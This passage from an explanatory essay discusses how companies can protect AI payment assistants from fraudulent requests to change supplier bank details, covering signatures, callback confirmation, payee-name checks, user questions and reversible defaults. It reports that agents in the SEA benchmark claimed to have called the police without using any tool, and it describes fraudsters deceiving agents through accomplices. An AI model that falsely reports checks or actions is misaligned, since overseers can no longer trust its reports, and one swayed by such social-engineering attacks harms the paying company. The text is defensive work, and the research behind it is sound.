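Where judgement isn't enough, the company needs evidence that the attacker doesn't control. Each way of getting it has costs and gaps.

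A digital signature lets software confirm that a message came from the holder of a particular key. If the paper supplier signed its emails, a fraudster writing from elsewhere couldn't forge the signature. But every supplier would have to set up signing and protect its key, and small firms may not bother. A fraudster who takes over the supplier's computer may also be able to sign messages. Even a valid signature doesn't show that the contents are true, since a dishonest employee of the supplier could sign an email that gives a personal bank account for payment.

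Confirmation through a second channel, such as a phone call to a number already on file, covers more cases. The call takes a few minutes, and the payment is delayed if nobody answers. The channel must be independent. In *Multimodal-SEA*, the hardest tasks gave the fraudster accomplices who answered the agent's enquiries, and the fraud's average success rate was 27.4%, compared with 19.9% when the agent had little chance to check. The two groups of tasks also differed in other ways, so accomplices may not explain the whole increase, but a false confirmation can be worse than none.

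Banks can automatically check whether a payee's name matches the account. For transfers in euros, the payer's bank asks the payee's bank, as Banco de España's *New Verification of Payee service launches for free on 9 October 2025* (2025) explains. The result is a match, a close match, no match, or that verification isn't possible. The check adds no charge to the transfer. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, processed 57.4 million of these requests between October 2025 and the end of February 2026.

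However, a result other than a match is weak evidence of fraud. Natixis CIB's *Verification of Payee* reports that about 80% of 180 million French checks in the first month found a full or partial match. Many of the remaining 36 million or so must have been for legitimate payments. An assistant that refused them all would block those payments, and one that asked the clerk each time would soon teach the clerk to click "approve" without checking. A match doesn't prove that a payment is legitimate either. If the fraudster's email says that the supplier now collects payments through another firm, and gives that firm's real name and account, the bank will report a match. The company should therefore send the bank the name in its own supplier register, never the name in the email.

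Answering an agent's questions takes attention, and people who get many of them stop reading them. Xiang and colleagues suggest that the agent ask early, as a new human assistant would, and learn from the answers. For example, it could ask once whether it may ever accept new bank details by email, instead of asking about every invoice. Li and colleagues propose letting users set a level of risk above which the agent must ask. With either approach, asking helps only if the user knows something the agent doesn't, because a clerk who has only the same email to go on can't tell whether it is true.

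The software should also run the checks itself or record them, because agents sometimes report checks that never happened. In *SEA*, models claimed to have called the police when they had not used any tool. Safety instructions reduced the success rate of attacks on GLM-5 from 61.8% to 36.9% but increased the model's false claims of this kind from 187 to 221. If the assistant tells the clerk that it has verified the new account, the clerk should be able to see the bank's answer.

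Finally, the company can choose the action that is easier to undo. Until somebody confirms the new account, the assistant could pay the old one. If the email was false, the real supplier gets its money on time. If it was true, the supplier may still control the old account. If not, the bank will normally return the payment, and the company can send it again a few days late. Wrongly refusing a real change therefore does little harm, so the company can refuse more often. OpenAI applies a similar idea to data. When ChatGPT is about to send a third party something it learned in a conversation, the software either shows the user what would be sent or blocks the transfer and has the agent try another way.

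Few other decisions have such a convenient default. The assistant can't send part of a contract to check whether the recipient is genuine, and if a manager cancels an order because of a misleading summary, correcting the summary won't restore the order.
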